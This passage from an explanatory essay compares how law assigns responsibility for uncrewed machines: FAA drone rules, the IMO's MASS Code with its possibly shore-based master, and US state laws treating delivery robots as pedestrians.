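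According to DroneXL, the most contested part of the proposal is the rule that decides which aircraft must give way. Pilots avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window, which a drone company's staff cannot do. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to yield to a drone. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft that are arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, flying in the controlled airspace around busy airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas.

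This would transfer one of the missing pilot's duties to the pilots of other aircraft. The pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter would have to spot and avoid small drones, which may be very difficult. The FAA asked for more comments on this provision in January. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft would communicate with and avoid each other.

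### Why a ship needs a master

Maritime law depends on a single person even more than traffic law does. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each country to ensure that a qualified master, or captain, is in charge of every ship that flies its flag. The country must also require masters to help people in danger at sea if they can do so without seriously endangering their own ship. Masters command the crew, deal with port officials and keep the ship's records. Outside help may be days away, so someone on board has needed the authority to make decisions.

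The master also serves as a check on the owner, which drivers mostly do not. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, the owner may not prevent the master from making a decision she judges necessary for safety at sea. For example, she can change course to avoid a storm even if the cargo will arrive late.

Having one person in charge also gives the authorities someone convenient to blame. In 2002 the damaged tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain after the Spanish government had ordered it away from the coast. Spain held the master, Apostolos Mangouras, in custody for 83 days, and its Supreme Court convicted him in 2016 of recklessly damaging the environment. He may have made serious mistakes, but other people had decided how to maintain the ship and where it could take shelter, so even a master who is aboard his ship can become a moral crumple zone.

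### A master who may be ashore

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for ships that can operate without a crew. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) keeps a human master responsible for the ship at all times, whether software or a remote operator is steering it. The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre, and should be able to intervene. If crew or other people are on board, the master should be too.

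This solution keeps the role of master but lets the master work from land. The Law of the Sea Convention does not explicitly require a master to be on board, so governments did not have to amend it or deem anyone to be the master. A master ashore can still overrule the company in principle, since the code preserves the master's "overriding authority". But she may find this harder in the company's own building, and her own life is not at risk if she gives in to the company.

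The code also separates doing a task from being responsible for the ship. It defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, so one program may steer while another supervises it, but only a human can be the master. The ship's approval documents should show which functions are autonomous or remote, which agent performs each one, who supervises it and where they are. Investigators can then look up who was supposed to be watching for other ships, which avoids much of the uncertainty that a deeming clause creates.

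The international convention on seafarers' training requires the officer on watch to be on the bridge or in a place directly associated with it, such as the chartroom. The code lets the country where the ship is registered treat a remote operations centre as such a place, even if it is hundreds of miles away. The watchkeeping rules can then also apply to staff on land. This treatment is close to the old legal fiction that Bordeaux is in London. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records that one delegation thought there was not yet enough experience of these centres to decide whether to treat them this way.

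The code covers rescue more fully than most laws on driverless cars cover helping an injured cyclist. Each ship should have a plan that lets its master assist people in distress. Its rescue equipment should work safely without a crew, and anyone it picks up should be able to talk to the operations centre. Read literally, though, the rule on where the master should be means that the master should be on board once a crewless ship has rescued a sailor, because there is then a person on board. IMO presumably did not intend this, since the people rescued would have little need to contact the centre if the master were on board with them.

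### The code's legal force

The code covers cargo ships and has been in effect since 1 July 2026, but governments do not have to apply it. Its provisions use the word "should", and ships must still comply with SOLAS and the other binding treaties. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) gives the plan for a mandatory version, which governments would adopt by July 2030 and which would enter into force in January 2032. Several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's report on the session.

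Governments intend to use the years in between to learn from ships in service. In May they ran out of time to discuss how to collect that experience, and postponed the discussion to a session in December 2026. One state wanted the code's preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for more autonomous ships. The adopted preamble does not mention liability, so a court can use the code to determine who was in command but not who must pay.

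### Whether one master may command several ships

Much of the saving from autonomous ships could come from letting one person command several. A working group agreed in April 2023 that this should be possible under certain conditions, but left others to decide those conditions, according to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session* (2023).

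The adopted code neither allows nor forbids a master to be in charge of several ships at once, so in practice the country where each ship is registered decides. A ship may have several masters during a voyage, but only one at a time, and a new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

One operations centre may run several ships. Each ship then needs its own document setting minimum staffing, and every country that issues such a document should approve the centre's overall plan for keeping watch. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind its approval.

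Under the section on alarms, "dedicated human operators, including the master", should be able to take control of the ship in an emergency until it is over. This suggests a practical limit on letting one master command several ships. A master with four ships in different oceans could probably take control when needed, because two of them would rarely be in trouble at once. If all four were in the same storm, or had the same faulty software, she could not give each her full attention. A country that allows shared command should therefore consider which risks the ships share as well as how many ships there are.

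### Robots that count as pedestrians

Several American states use a legal fiction that treats the small robots that deliver food and parcels along pavements as pedestrians. Virginia passed the first such law in 2017, and Florida followed that year. Florida's statute gives a "personal delivery device" on a pavement or crossing the rights and duties of a pedestrian, but the robot must yield to human pedestrians and not unreasonably interfere with them.

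A delivery robot in Florida may travel only while its operator is actively controlling or monitoring it. The operator is the business or agent that controls or monitors the robot, so a customer who orders a pizza is not the operator. The robot must carry an identifying number and the operator's contact details, and its owner needs at least $100,000 of liability insurance. Florida therefore treats a company or a person as the operator of a delivery robot, but only the software as the operator of a driverless taxi.

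Calling the robot a pedestrian means legislators have far fewer new rules to write, because existing law already covers when a pedestrian may cross and what a driver must do. Pedestrians do not need a licence, so nobody has to decide whether the robot has one. The fiction works less well when a robot is unlike a person on foot. Pennsylvania's 2020 law also treats delivery robots as pedestrians, but it lets them weigh up to 550 pounds (250 kg) without cargo and travel at up to 25 miles per hour on some roads, and a robot at those limits is more like a motorcycle than a pedestrian.

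Even a small robot may lack a pedestrian's common sense. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair, reported that a delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. A human pedestrian would almost certainly have moved. Florida's duty to yield covers this situation, but it helps only if the robot recognises the wheelchair or the person monitoring the robot responds in time.

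### Why the answers differ

| Machine | Who takes the missing person's place | What lawmakers kept | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone under Part 107 | A certified remote pilot | One human who can see the aircraft and control it | Long flights and large fleets, except by waiver |
| Drone under the proposed Part 108 | The company, with a supervisor and flight coordinators | A permit that the FAA can withdraw | A pilot with her own certificate to lose |
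| Autonomous cargo ship | A human master, who may be ashore | One person with authority over the ship | A master who is always on the spot |
| Delivery robot in Florida | The business or agent that monitors it | The existing rules for pavements and crossings | A licensed person in charge |

Traffic affects how much a remote human can do. A master ashore may have many minutes to respond to another ship on the open sea, but much less time in a crowded port. Under the code, each ship's documents should specify the traffic it can handle. A control-room supervisor has a second or two to stop a driverless taxi at a red light. Pavements are crowded, but a delivery robot at walking pace covers less than two metres in a second and can usually stop safely, so loose monitoring is more acceptable for a robot than for a car.

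Tradition explains much of the difference between ships and drones. Seafarers, courts and treaties have relied on masters for centuries, so removing the master would have meant rewriting many rules at once. Some governments also worry about seafarers' jobs, and the Cook Islands asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition for those from developing countries. The FAA's remote pilot certificate dates only from 2016, so the agency has less established practice to change, and delivery robots had no crew to replace.

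The number of machines per person may matter most. A large cargo ship earns enough to cover the wages of its own master, but a drone delivering a $15 meal doesn't earn enough to cover those of its own pilot. When one employee watches dozens of machines, naming her as the operator reveals little about who could have prevented a crash. That is a good reason for Part 108 to make the company responsible. If countries let one master command a fleet, shipping will face the same problem. The shipping company, which already has to run a safety management system, would have to answer for how many ships it assigned to each master.
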